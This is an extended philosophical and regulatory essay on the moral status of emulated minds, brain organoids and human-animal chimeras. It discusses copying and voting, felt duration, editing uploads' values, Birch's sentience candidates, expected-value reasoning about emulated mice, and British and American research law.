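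In a mailing-list reply, Bruno (2008) called the ethical argument "wishful thinking". The objection has some force, because a view can be true even if it would make ethics pointless. The argument about evidence is harder to dismiss, because anyone who stops trusting measurements in an infinite universe also loses the reasons for thinking the universe is infinite.

To count duplicated minds, we need a way to tell one run of a program from two. Bostrom imagines slicing every wire and component of a computer in half lengthwise and putting insulation between the halves. Once each half could respond independently to different inputs, there are two minds. If an engineer only doubles each component for safety, and the signals merge after every step, there is still one mind. Bostrom argues that cases in between can involve a fractional amount of experience.

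The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. A laboratory has little use for a thousand identical runs, because they would all give the same result. It would instead give the mice different doses of a drug. Their experiences would soon diverge, and there would then be many pains even if Unification is true.

Copying would also make voting rights hard to assign. If Rosa's upload made a thousand copies of itself the night before an election, each copy could suffer, so each would have a full claim not to be hurt. But if each could also vote, anyone with enough hardware could gain votes by making copies, which Sandberg calls "ballot box stuffing". If none could vote, a thousand adults would have no say in the laws that governed them.

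One solution would be for copies to share the original's vote and property until they had lived separate lives for some years. A copy could complain about receiving a thousandth of a vote, though it would remember deciding to make the copies. Another solution would be to limit copying. Most people think that adults may decide how many children to have, and that society should support children whose parents cannot. If an adult could make a thousand dependants overnight, no society could afford to uphold both principles, and payments could shrink as in Shulman and Bostrom's basic income example.

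### An hour at a hundred times normal speed

Suppose that an emulation running at 100 times normal speed faces one hour of severe pain, in which it would have as many thoughts and sensations as a person has in 100 hours. A human patient faces ten hours of equally intense pain, and the only technician on duty can help just one of them. The patient stands to suffer ten times as much as the emulation if suffering is measured by clock time, but only a tenth as much if it is measured by experienced time.

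According to the principle of subjective rate of time, when the length of an experience matters morally, its felt duration is what counts. By this principle, the technician should help the emulation. Most people who imagine the case from the emulation's side will probably agree, but Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, doubts that anyone has explained why felt duration should matter in itself.

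Mogensen first sets aside beliefs about how long an experience lasted. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain. If felt duration matters, it has to be part of the experience, and he considers two theories of what it might be.

People in car crashes often report that time slowed down, and one theory is that their thoughts sped up while events around them did not. Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse just because someone's thoughts speed up. This seems right about the crash, but it has little bearing on the emulation, whose pain speeds up along with its thoughts. If its virtual surroundings run as fast as it does, nothing seems slow to it.

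On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and more frames make an event feel longer. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter, since a mind with continuous experience would have no frames to count and could still suffer. More frames would make pain worse if people were briefly unconscious between frames and the extra ones filled the gaps. But then the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, and it could increase only until the gaps were full. If each frame and gap lasted 40 milliseconds, filling the gaps could only double the pain. For the emulation's hour to be 100 times as bad, ordinary people would have to be unconscious for 99% of their waking lives.

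Mogensen sets out the best case for the principle in order to answer it. In the thought experiment, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her whole life twice, once in under an hour and once over several decades. The computations are identical, so both lives feel the same from the inside. The natural conclusion is that they contain equal amounts of good and bad experience, and that clock time is irrelevant.

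Mogensen objects that it begs the question to assume that lives which feel the same must be equally good or bad. He adds that even if Simone's fast and slow lives are equally good or bad, the reason might be some other property they share, so that neither clock time nor felt time matters in itself. This second point would be a problem for the principle as a theory, but it would hardly help the technician. If whatever makes pain bad is the same in both lives, an hour at 100 times normal speed contains as much of it as 100 hours at normal speed.

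A faster emulation also needs faster help. If a technician takes ten minutes to answer an alarm, an emulation running at a hundred times normal speed waits for almost 17 hours. Anyone running minds at that speed should have software that pauses them automatically. Running an upload slowly can harm it too. At a hundredth of normal speed, Rosa's upload would see her husband age a year in what felt like less than four days. Sandberg has raised the idea of "time-rate rights", which might entitle an upload to run at the speed of the people around it.

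### Who controls the machine

An uploaded person would run on a computer that somebody else may own. Sandberg suggests giving emulated people strict privacy and either ownership or legal protection of their hardware, perhaps with encryption and tamper-resistant machines. Privacy matters more for an upload than for most people, because anyone who copied the upload's files could read their memories, or run a second copy and question it. Sandberg points out that copies would also be obvious witnesses against one another in court. Existing property law is little help here. Webb finds it ironic that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fruit fly has over its own connectome.

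Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that legal protections like these don't address an upload's dependence on its operator. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which you are vulnerable to someone if you need something to flourish, only that person can provide it, and they are free to withhold it. An upload needs its operator for everything, including its continued existence. Adults sometimes trust other people with their lives, as when they board a plane, but they do so by choice and for a limited time. Nobody can ask an emulation before creating it, and it might stay dependent for as long as it exists.

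Chomanski tests this with a story in which a genie makes Balthasar an offer. The genie will turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but the child will carry a hidden device that lets Balthasar change its moods and personality or kill it at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. Real people are somewhere in between, so the answer depends on whether institutions can keep them from abusing such power.

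He doubts that a central authority could do this, because the officials who licensed and inspected the operators would be as self-interested and badly informed as the operators. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and says there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. Sandberg's legal safeguards would depend on the same sort of officials.

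Chomanski prefers to protect uploads through competition. Uploads that could earn money would pay agencies to protect them, and could switch if an agency served them badly. Rival agencies would look for mistreated uploads because each one would be a possible customer. Countries might also compete for uploads as taxpaying citizens. An emulated dog cannot sign a contract, so he suggests letting other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages.

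The proposal depends on uploads having money. Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) predicted that uploads would multiply quickly and their wages would fall. The poorest uploads, who would probably need protection most, might then be unable to pay for it.

A more basic problem is that an upload can change agencies only if its operator lets it. The operator controls the upload's messages and could alter it so that it never wanted to leave. A public authority would probably have to guarantee every upload a way to communicate with outsiders and a right to move to other hardware, and force operators to comply. That authority would have all the weaknesses Chomanski describes. Competition could still improve matters once uploads had those rights. Chomanski presents competition as one proposal among others, with many details missing.

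### Editing what an upload wants

In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's makers want a reliable worker. When she has thoughts they disapprove of, they cause her stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having them. They adjust her until she deeply holds the values they chose and feels that those values are her own. They also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on them. They find she does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap after a nice holiday, so they keep returning her to that state.

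Emma might sincerely tell us that she loves her job. If all that matters is how a life feels, or whether someone gets what they want, a contented Emma may be better off than many people with jobs. Her contentment does count for something, since a miserable servant would be worse off.

Suppose that the upload of a woman named Rosa refuses to work for its operator, who then edits it to enjoy the work. The operator has overridden a refusal. The upload's later enthusiasm does not show that it agreed to the edit, and cannot justify the edit that produced it. The same is true of an uplifted animal's gratitude for being uplifted. If the upload had asked for help with a fear of heights, editing it would be more like therapy, particularly if the upload could reverse the change.

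Before relying on an edited upload's approval, an operator could restart a backup from before the edit, explain what the edited version now does all day, and ask whether it objects. This test is impossible with humans, and the backup's answer would be better evidence than the edited version's. But restarting the backup would create another person with a claim to go on living, and deleting it for objecting would be worse than the original edit.

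The test doesn't work when the makers chose an emulation's desires before it had any, because there is no earlier self to consult. Such a servant might never have wanted anything else and would not otherwise have existed, but its makers would still owe it care. On the Kantian view, they would also wrong it by making it unable to question its purposes. If they removed its aversion to thinking about its values, told it how it came to have them, and gave it somewhere else to go, a decision to stay would mean much more. Emma's makers could not do this without putting their business at risk, because they are selling a worker who will not leave.

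## How to treat beings whose consciousness is uncertain

Bradley and Saad assume in their story that Emma is conscious. People who made a real emulation, or grew neuron cultures far more complex than today's, would not know whether their creation was conscious. They might treat a suffering being as equipment, or protect something that feels nothing to the detriment of people or animals that do feel.

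### Two kinds of error

Kate Bainbridge was 26 when an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) writes that her doctors presumed she was unconscious, so nobody told her why she had a feeding tube. When she could use a keyboard again, she wrote that she had tried holding her breath to escape the pain of having her mouth suctioned.

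Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that treating a conscious being as if it were not conscious tends to be worse than the opposite mistake, which may waste time and money but seldom causes such serious harm. The philosophers Sebo and Long, in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030*, suspect that the first mistake is also more common, because people have a strong motive to see the beings they exploit as objects.

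*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) replies that "err on the side of caution" leaves open which error to avoid. People who most want to spare fish pain will restrict fishing on weak evidence that fish can feel, while people who most want to protect the livelihoods and freedom of those who fish will wait for stronger evidence. The paper adds that Bainbridge's case needs no special principle, because even a small chance of her suffering would outweigh the downsides of sedating her.

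Their objection is especially important for altered minds, because precautions for a being that might be conscious can harm one that clearly is. If a laboratory refuses to experiment on brain organoids because they might feel pain, it may instead use mice, which almost certainly feel pain. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, accepts this and warns against being so careful with organoids that they can no longer replace animals.

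### Birch's sentience candidates

Birch suggests that policymakers ask whether a being is a "sentience candidate" rather than whether it is sentient. A being is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if people know enough to identify what might harm the being and to design precautions. A being that falls short, but might qualify after more research, is an "investigation priority". Birch counts adult insects as candidates and spiders as investigation priorities.

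In practice, a being is a sentience candidate if at least one credible scientific theory implies that it can feel. The most restrictive theories that Birch takes seriously limit sentience to primates. The least restrictive extend it to any animal with a midbrain or, in insects, a structure that does the same job. Birch sets other theories aside for practical purposes, even though nobody can disprove them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines someone who warns that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain, but only on Tuesdays. We can ignore this warning because nothing supports it over any other advice about soap.

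The lack of a working brainstem, the part of the brain that regulates sleeping and waking, is a better reason to doubt that current brain organoids are conscious than their small size. Some organoids have about a million neurons, roughly as many as a bee, so size alone does not rule out consciousness. Scientists disagree about whether the top of the brainstem produces experiences itself or only enables the cortex to produce them, but they agree that a human whose brainstem has permanently stopped working feels nothing.

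Birch proposes a "brainstem rule". If an organoid grows or connects to a working brainstem that gives it sleep-wake cycles, it becomes a sentience candidate, however small it is. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would also count. Meeting the rule would not prove that an organoid was sentient, and an organoid might become a candidate in some other way. If a type of organoid qualified, governments could ban making it, at least temporarily, or require ethical review like that for animal experiments.

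Birch takes the possibility seriously partly because of a 2019 experiment in which Trujillo and colleagues grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded their electrical activity. They trained a statistical model to estimate the age of premature babies from brain recordings. The model also estimated the age of organoids older than 25 weeks better than chance. This shows some similarity in how organoids and babies' brains develop, but the organoids were tiny pieces of one kind of tissue and may have differed from a baby's brain in every way that matters for feeling.

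*Neural Organoids* (2026) argues that restrictions make sense only once there is evidence of a non-trivial likelihood that a type of organoid has good or bad experiences, and that such evidence is unlikely in the near to medium term. Birch does not want to restrict current organoids either, but unlike the paper, he names a development that should prompt a review. This seems useful even if that development is decades away.

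Once something is called a candidate, people still have to decide how to treat it. Birch wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and would ask panels of ordinary citizens to judge whether they are. A panel would consider whether a measure was acceptable in principle, adequate, no more than necessary, and consistent with how society handles similar risks.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that such panels could master the science, and expect them to favour human interests. They imagine giving each species seats according to its numbers, its chance of being sentient and its degree of sentience. If insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience, they would have about a hundred representatives for every human one. Nobody would set up such a panel, but Birch's principles do not explain why. The critics admit that leaving the decision to politicians or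 scientists is also unattractive.

### 10,000 emulated mice

Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that we should give some weight to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally. We already treat other risks this way. A drunk driver will probably get home without hitting anyone, but the chance of an accident is still a reason not to drive. For the sake of argument, Sebo and Robert Long treat any chance of 0.1% or more as non-negligible, though they think the true threshold is much lower.

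If a being might matter morally, we can take that chance into account in at least two ways. On one version of the precautionary principle, we assume that the possible harm to it will happen. On the expected value principle, we multiply the harm by its probability, so a being with a 10% chance of mattering gets 10% of the weight it would have if it certainly mattered.

Suppose researchers can test a drug on 100 living mice or, to try many more doses, on 10,000 emulated ones. The test causes an hour of pain to any sentient mouse. If we treat the living mice as certain to be sentient, they will suffer 100 hours of pain in total. If each emulated mouse has a 1% chance of being sentient, their expected total is also 100 hours (10,000 × 0.01 × 1 hour), so the two experiments are equally bad by this measure.

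| Chance that each emulation can feel | Expected pain of the emulations | Better choice if we multiply | Better choice if we treat any chance of 0.1% or more as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 hours | Living mice | Living mice |
| 1% | 100 hours | Neither | Living mice |
| 0.1% | 10 hours | Emulated mice | Living mice |
| 0.01% | 1 hour | Emulated mice | Emulated mice |

The answer depends heavily on the 1%, which nobody can measure. One researcher might think there is a 20% chance that software can be conscious at all and, if it can, a 5% chance that these emulations are accurate enough, which gives 1% overall. A colleague who put the chances at 50% and 20% would get 10%, and would choose the living mice. Neither estimate is obviously unreasonable. Both researchers are also guessing that an emulated mouse would suffer as intensely as a living one.

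Even people who agree on the 1% might reject the method because it ignores how the risk is spread. The emulations all run on the same kind of software, so probably either all of them can feel or none can. Using them would then have a 99% chance of causing no pain and a 1% chance of causing 10,000 hours of it, while using the living mice would almost certainly cause 100 hours.

A strictly cautious person might choose the living mice to avoid the worst outcome. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe this attitude as accepting a sure loss of 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, although the expected loss from that risk is only 5. Someone else might think a speculative worry about software doesn't justify inflicting pain that is certain on real animals. The second attitude seems more reasonable here, provided the researchers use no more emulations than they need. With 1,000 emulations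 instead of 10,000, the expected pain would fall to 10 hours.

Copying also creates a problem for any threshold below which we ignore a chance of sentience. Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, and a million emulations each undergo an hour of what would be pain if they were sentient. At a 0.1% chance of sentience, we would count 1,000 expected hours of pain, but at 0.09% we would count none. It is hard to believe that such a small difference matters so much. Without a threshold, however, almost any chance of sentience could be decisive if there were enough copies.

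### Whether this reasoning would sacrifice humans

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that principles like these could radically lower the priority of human interests. If each of the world's roughly 10 billion billion insects has a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, and moral concern is proportional to that capacity, insects together matter over a thousand times as much as humanity. They also imagine people living modestly as janitors on a planet covered with computers, because there is a 1% chance that the computers host a hundred trillion blissful minds. The expected number of minds is then a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today.

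Sebo accepts part of this. In a 2023 article he defended what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that if a population of ants would enjoy more total pleasure than a population of humans, we should prefer the ants, other things being equal. But he gives practical reasons to keep looking after ourselves: we have special ties to other people, we often know better how to help them, and we cannot care for anyone else for long if we neglect our own needs. He also favours policies that benefit both humans and other beings.

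His two critics find this too mild. They ask why, if the interests of insects outweigh ours so heavily, he assumes that we should meet our own needs first. One is tempted to accept that humanity deserves less priority than it usually gets, while the other would rather change any principle that implies this.

The trouble seems to come mainly from adding up interests across huge populations. If we were certain that the computers hosted a hundred trillion happy minds, the case for serving them would be a hundred times stronger. Someone who thinks, as DeGrazia and Millum do, that people have rights against being sacrificed for a greater total can resist that case whether or not we are certain, and can still use probabilities to choose between two experiments on mice.

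### Pigs with human cells

In 2023 scientists in Guangzhou grew largely human kidneys inside pig embryos for up to 28 days. *Pigs with human brain cells and biological chips* (Koplin, 2023) reports that some human cells also appeared in the embryos' brains. A pig born from such an embryo would almost certainly be sentient, as other pigs are, but we might not know whether it had gained capacities that would make killing it as wrong as killing a person.

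Koplin and Wilkinson (2019), in *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras*, point out that we would be unsure what a chimeric pig's mind was like, and that we also disagree about which mental capacities matter morally. Even a perfect test of the pig's memory and self-awareness would not resolve that disagreement.

Koplin and Wilkinson show how small the risk would have to be by imagining a transplant programme that normally grows kidneys in pigs with no human brain cells. In a certain percentage of cases this fails, and doctors grow the kidney in a human fetus instead, then kill the baby a few minutes after birth. Some people would accept the programme only if the percentage were zero. Others would weigh the deaths against the lives saved, but most would still insist on a very low percentage. Koplin and Wilkinson suggest that we should be similarly demanding about the chance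 that a chimeric pig has the status of a human child.

Two rules might guide how we treat beings whose consciousness is uncertain. The stricter one forbids an action if we reasonably fear that it will seriously harm beings with full moral status. But sometimes doing nothing would also expose such beings to serious harm, so the rule would forbid both options. The more lenient rule allows the risky action only if no safer alternative would bring the same benefit. Under this rule, surgeons could use organs from chimeric pigs only if they had no other way to meet the need for organs.

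Koplin and Wilkinson apply both rules to ordinary pigs. In one experiment, a small pig knew where food was hidden, and a larger one learned to follow it and take the food. The small pig then began to wait until its rival was far away, out of sight or busy before going to the food. This behaviour may be less clever than it looks, but it makes it hard to be sure that pigs have none of the capacities that might give them high moral status. People who eat pork can also eat something else, whereas patients who need a kidney may have no alternative. If the doubt is a reason not to farm chimeras for organs, it also seems to be a reason not to farm pigs for meat.

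A critic could answer that a chimera is much more likely than an ordinary pig to have a person's status. Koplin and Wilkinson reply that the critic would have to name a capacity that chimeras might have and that pigs certainly lack. This requirement is too strict, since a large enough difference in probability would also justify different treatment. Their stronger point is that saving a life can justify a much greater risk than enjoying bacon can, so pig farming could not be defended just by showing that chimeras are moderately more likely to have that status.

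### Comparing a chimera, a dish of neurons and an emulation

Different evidence is missing in each case, and some of it is much easier to obtain.

| Being | Best evidence that it can feel | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse or pig with human brain cells | The host animal's own brain and behaviour | Knowledge of how the human cells change what it feels or understands |
| Flat layer of neurons on a chip | Living neurons that can learn | A brainstem, a body and natural behaviour |
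| Accurate emulation of a mouse (hypothetical) | The same organisation and behaviour as a living mouse | Living tissue, and a test that both functionalists and their opponents would accept |

Chimeras have the strongest case for protection, and most of that case does not depend on precaution. Birch considers them clearly sentient because the host animals are, so they should get at least the care owed to ordinary animals of their species. Even a mouse engineered to lack a cortex would be a sentience candidate, because it would still have a midbrain. The usual signs of welfare may be misleading in altered animals, which is a good reason for extra checks and generous pain relief. There is much less reason to treat today's chimeric mice as possible persons, since nobody has found any new mental capacity in them.

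Precaution is hardest to justify for today's neurons on a chip. They do not meet the brainstem rule, and their skill at simple games is poor evidence of feeling. This could change, but researchers would have a fair chance of noticing because they could check for a working brainstem or sleep-wake cycles.

An accurate emulation of a mouse would be a harder case. Birch points out that an emulated animal brain might be sentient without seeming very intelligent. He would take seriously any theory on which the right computations are enough for consciousness. He also warns that people may design machines to show whatever signs of sentience others look for. The people building the emulation would adjust its software until it behaved like a mouse, so a flinch would be weaker evidence of sentience than it is in a living mouse.

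Sandberg advises assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, so an emulated mouse would get the same protection as a living one even if we don't know whether it is conscious. This seems sensible when protection is easy, as with a program that pauses the emulation when it shows signs of distress. It is less clearly right when protecting the emulation means hurting a living mouse instead. Birch thinks that rules for artificial sentience should "run ahead" of current technology. This is particularly important for emulations, because further experiments might never settle whether they are conscious, and one mistake could affect millions of copies.

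### Whether to make such beings at all

Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a dilemma about machines that might or might not deserve the same rights as people. Suppose a fire threatens a night guard and a computer running six emulated people, and firefighters can save only one or the other. Saving the computer would mean letting a man die for software if the emulations feel nothing, but saving the guard would mean letting six people die if the emulations are conscious. Giving the emulations half the rights of a person would not solve the problem, because that would be too little if they are conscious and too much if they feel nothing.

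In "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza advise designers to avoid creating artificial intelligences whose moral status is unclear. This advice extends naturally to emulations and living tissue. Companies that make video games could easily follow it.

Medical researchers would find this advice much harder to follow. They want human brain tissue because it resembles a human brain, but the closer the resemblance, the stronger the reason to suspect that the tissue can feel. A model of depression may be useful only if it reproduces something like distress. The advice could also drive researchers back to ordinary mice, which laboratories hurt even though hardly anyone doubts that mice are sentient. And if "unclear" covers every disagreement about moral status, then Koplin and Wilkinson's argument implies that breeding ordinary pigs also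 breaks the rule.

Researchers could follow a weaker version, based on Koplin and Wilkinson's more lenient rule. They would create a being of doubtful status only for an important purpose that no less troubling method could serve, and they would agree beforehand on how to care for it and when to stop. A team testing whether a drug calms overactive neurons could often use a flat culture. If it needed to see how a seizure spreads through the cortex, it might use a larger organoid without a brainstem. It would need a much stronger reason to add a working brainstem. Making the model more realistic would not be enough unless the added realism could change how doctors treat patients.

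## What research rules and law protect now

The rules for making a being of doubtful moral status differ greatly depending on whether it is an animal, a cell culture or a program. Altered animals have the most protection because the law treats them as animals. The rules for neurons in a dish mainly protect the person who donated the cells, and animal welfare law does not cover emulations.

### Altered animals as animals

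In Britain, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 covers any experiment that may cause a "protected animal" at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a skilfully given injection. According to the Home Office's *Guidance on the use of Human Material in Animals* (2016), protected animals are all living vertebrates other than humans, and living cephalopods such as octopuses. A mouse with human neurons therefore has the same protection as any other mouse. Researchers need a licence, and the government must weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefits before granting one.

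The Act protects mammals before birth during the last third of gestation. It also protects a younger fetus if the researchers intend to let it live into the last third and the procedure is likely to make it suffer then. This second rule is close to Harman's view that damaging an early embryo's brain wrongs an animal only if the animal goes on to live.

The protection still allows a great deal of harm. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* reports that British laboratories carried out about 2.76 million procedures on animals in 2022, 41,418 of which caused severe suffering.

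American law has bigger gaps. The federal Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, so it does not cover the xenocortical mice. Laboratories that accept federal health research money must follow a separate policy, which covers all live vertebrates and requires a committee to approve experiments on them. A company that used only mice and its own money could operate without being subject to either the Act or the policy.

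These laws mostly classify animals by species and ignore what a particular animal can do. Britain forbids experiments on great apes, for example, but the ban would not cover a macaque with a chimpanzee's abilities.

### Extra rules for human cells in animals

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes the main international guidelines on chimeras. They are not law, but many universities and journals expect scientists to follow them. The latest update, in August 2025, changed only the section on embryo models made from stem cells, so the rules on chimeras date from 2021 (ISSCR, 2025). The ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) sorts experiments roughly as follows:

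| Experiment | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Growing a brain organoid in a dish | No special review |
| Putting human neural cells into the brain of an animal after birth | Approval from an animal research committee, with added expertise in stem cells or development |
| Putting human stem cells into an animal embryo that stays in a dish | A report to a specialised oversight body |
| Putting them into an embryo or fetus that will develop in an animal's womb | Full specialised review, with pauses to check where the human cells have gone |
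| Breeding together chimeras that could produce human eggs or sperm | Forbidden |
| Putting a chimeric embryo into the womb of a human or an ape | Forbidden |

For research that puts human cells in an animal's brain, the guidelines also call for data on normal animals, small pilot studies and continuous monitoring. The committee must be able to change the experiment or withdraw animals from it. Farahany and Seth (2026) point out in *Xenocortical mice* that the guidelines don't specify which capacities to measure or which findings should pause a study. A committee could therefore receive regular reports of an animal's odd behaviour without knowing when to act.

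The ISSCR has defended its permissive approach by arguing that researchers can avoid problems of moral status if they raise chimeras in conditions that stop them developing the relevant mental abilities. Koplin makes a more serious objection to this argument. Someone could raise human children that way too, and nobody thinks this would make it acceptable to use them in research. The objection seems decisive if the animal already has the potential for those abilities and would be worse off without them.

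The US National Academies' 2021 report on organoids and chimeras paid more attention to what the animals could feel. According to Farahany and Seth, it concluded that rodents probably have emotions already, so researchers should look for changes in those emotions by comparing altered animals with unaltered ones. According to a Nature feature, the committee found existing regulation adequate but wanted the field watched closely. The report also described three levels of ethical review, but it listed transplants into newborn mice as an example of the level that needs no additional review, and it set no criteria for moving an experiment to a higher level.

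None of this amounts to the assurances Streiffer wanted before anyone raised an animal's status. One expert's written answers to the committee, published by the National Academies, went further than the rules do. The expert wrote that a chimeric macaque with a chimpanzee's abilities might also have some of a chimpanzee's needs, such as a longer period of maternal care. The expert wanted animals with human neural tissue to go to sanctuaries, where scientists could study them gently.

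### The British categories and American hybrid bans

Britain sorts experiments on animals containing human material into three categories, which the Academy of Medical Sciences proposed in 2011. The Academy's *Government adopts Academy recommendations* describes the first as experiments that raise no issues beyond those of ordinary animal research. Experiments in the second category need advice from a national expert body, the Animals in Science Committee, and include work that might make an animal's brain work more like a human's or make its skin or face look human. The third category is for experiments that nobody should do for now, such as giving a monkey enough human neurons that it might start to behave like a human.

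This scheme comes closer than the others to regulating what an animal's mind is like. But because it screens for human-like changes, it could miss a pig that had become much more fearful in a way that is normal for pigs.

A separate British law covers embryos that mix human and animal DNA. If the human DNA predominates, researchers need a licence from the fertility regulator and cannot keep the embryo for more than 14 days or place it in a womb. The law does not define "predominate". The Home Office guidance suggests that the regulator would also consider whether human "functionality" might predominate, which could matter for an embryo whose few human cells would all form its brain.

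Louisiana and Arizona make it a crime to create some human-animal hybrids, including a non-human life form whose brain comes wholly or mostly from human neural tissue. Both states make an exception for human tissue transplanted into an animal after birth. Farahany and Seth think the xenocortical mice undermine the reason for this exception, since a transplant after birth gave the mice a cortex made almost entirely of human cells. The mice might be legal even without the exception, because most of the neurons in their whole brains are still mouse neurons. But a team could use the same method to replace much more of a brain, and the exception would still apply.

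### Oversight of the xenocortical mice

Stanford's stem cell and animal care committees approved the study. They mainly check where the cells came from and how staff care for the animals, and neither is meant to judge whether a mouse's mind has changed. The researchers therefore chose to set up the external ethics board on which Farahany served. The board included patient representation, according to the Science Media Centre. The cell donors had specifically agreed to have their cells transplanted into living animals.

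Farahany told WYSO that the team had been "incredibly thoughtful", though her praise is not independent evidence that the board worked well. She also acknowledged the lack of clear norms and thought the mice should probably receive greater ethical care than ordinary ones.

The six-month limit shows how hard it is to write a good stopping rule. It was apparently meant to end the study before the graft could connect with the thalamus. But Farahany and Seth report that the mice already had substantial connections of this kind three to four months after birth, though they still lacked some cells that such networks need to work on a large scale. A rule based on the connections might have ended the study much earlier.

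Farahany and Seth want independent review to become compulsory at certain points, such as when researchers plan to let the human tissue mature for longer, join several organoids together or use a new species. Some results would also require review, such as signs that an animal had gained an ability its species lacks or was worse off than an ordinary animal. The grafted mice avoided the centre of a dark chamber, which might have triggered a review as a sign that they were worse off.

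Farahany and Seth also propose a three-part written record. Before the transplant, researchers would describe the cells and the host animal, and justify the planned end date. During the study, they would report welfare checks at fixed intervals to committees with the power to change, pause or end it. On publication, they would report a standard set of tests of the animals' welfare, possible consciousness and any human-like abilities. Farahany and Seth compare this to the "system cards" that accompany new AI models.

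The committees would also need to count the harm of creating the apallial mice, as Lavazza does. If a committee counted only the transplant's effects, it might record an improvement in an animal that the researchers had first disabled.

Nobody knows what an altered animal is like until someone has made it. Fixed checks cannot change that, but they can limit how many animals suffer before anyone finds out. Farahany and Seth would also require anyone who wants to use pigs or monkeys to show what those animals would make possible that rodents would not.

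### Neurons in a dish

In *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, the Stanford bioethicist Henry Greely describes a gap in American research oversight. One kind of committee reviews research on people and another reviews research on animals, but an organoid is neither, so no committee has the job of reviewing organoid research for the organoid's own sake.

British law protects donors through the Human Tissue Act 2004, which is based on consent. But the Act excludes cell lines because they are grown outside the body. Most brain organoids come from cell lines, which researchers usually order from a bank. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* concludes that hardly any regulation applies to making these organoids. If a company grew the neurons for a game-playing chip from a cell line, the Act would seem not to cover those neurons either.

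Donors usually give "broad consent", which covers research that nobody has planned yet. Someone who gave a skin sample might be surprised to learn that it had become brain tissue in a rat. They might also have a practical reason to care, because an organoid carries its donor's genes and could reveal a neurological disorder. Farahany and Seth would ask donors specifically about transplants into animals. Alternatively, donors could authorise a standing committee to approve new uses with their interests in mind.

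Better donor consent would still not protect an organoid that could suffer. Donors can object to an experiment on their own behalf, but their agreement doesn't make pain in the tissue acceptable. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* suggests limiting how long or how far organoids may develop, and setting up a specialist committee to follow the science. It warns against simply copying the rules for animals. Under those rules, researchers must replace animals where they can, and they often use organoids instead. If researchers also had to replace sentient organoids, the obvious substitute would be animals.

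### Calls for international oversight

In *Science* in November 2025, seventeen scientists and bioethicists from five countries called for an international body to monitor neural organoid research and advise on ethics and policy, according to a press report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The same month, Stanford and the Dana Foundation led a meeting at Asilomar in California. Its report warned against premature bans and recommended a continuing international process that could respond quickly to new findings.

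Progress Educational Trust's *securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* more modestly calls for shared guidance on best practice, because researchers and ethics committees have no common standards. In October 2026, Farahany and Seth still described an international process as urgently needed, and said that no existing guidance specified what should trigger closer review. An international body could at least agree on those triggers, but it would have no power over a laboratory unless governments or funders adopted its advice.

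### Simulated animals and uploaded people

An emulated mouse is not a "living vertebrate", so the British Act does not protect it. The Act's protection begins at stages such as the last third of gestation, hatching, or the point at which a fish can feed itself. Software has no such stages, so it is hard to argue convincingly that even a perfect emulation is alive in the Act's sense. Ministers can extend the Act to more invertebrates without a new Act of Parliament, as they did for the common octopus in 1993, but they have no similar power to add software.

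American law has the same limit. The federal policy on funded research covers live vertebrates, and the Animal Welfare Act covers certain warm-blooded animals. An emulated fruit fly would be even further from protection, because neither covers living flies.

The British Act might even require researchers to use emulations. It forbids licensing work on protected animals if a satisfactory method exists that does not use them. Suppose a laboratory could test a drug equally well on 100 living mice or 10,000 emulated ones. If it chose the living mice because it feared that the emulations could suffer, the government might have to refuse the licence.

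Research on an uploaded person would be in a similar position. The US federal rules on human research define a human subject as a living individual, and nobody wrote that definition with software in mind. The rules would protect Rosa if she joined a scanning study while alive. After her death, they would protect her upload only if the authorities accepted it as a living individual.

### Elephants in court

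A legal person can hold rights and have a court enforce them. Companies are legal persons even though they have no minds, so legal personhood differs from personhood in the philosophical sense. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has tried to win legal personhood for animals through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention.

The Nonhuman Rights Project sought the release of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had passed a test of self-recognition by using a mirror to find a mark on her own head. New York's highest court rejected the claim five to two in 2022. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care, but held that intelligence and autonomy do not determine who can use habeas corpus. In its view, habeas corpus protects humans because they are human. The majority also noted that animals cannot take on legal duties,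 and worried about how a ruling for Happy would affect farming, pet ownership and medical research.

The two dissenting judges thought Happy's abilities and the conditions of her confinement did matter. One of them, Rowan Wilson, pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law denied them most other rights.

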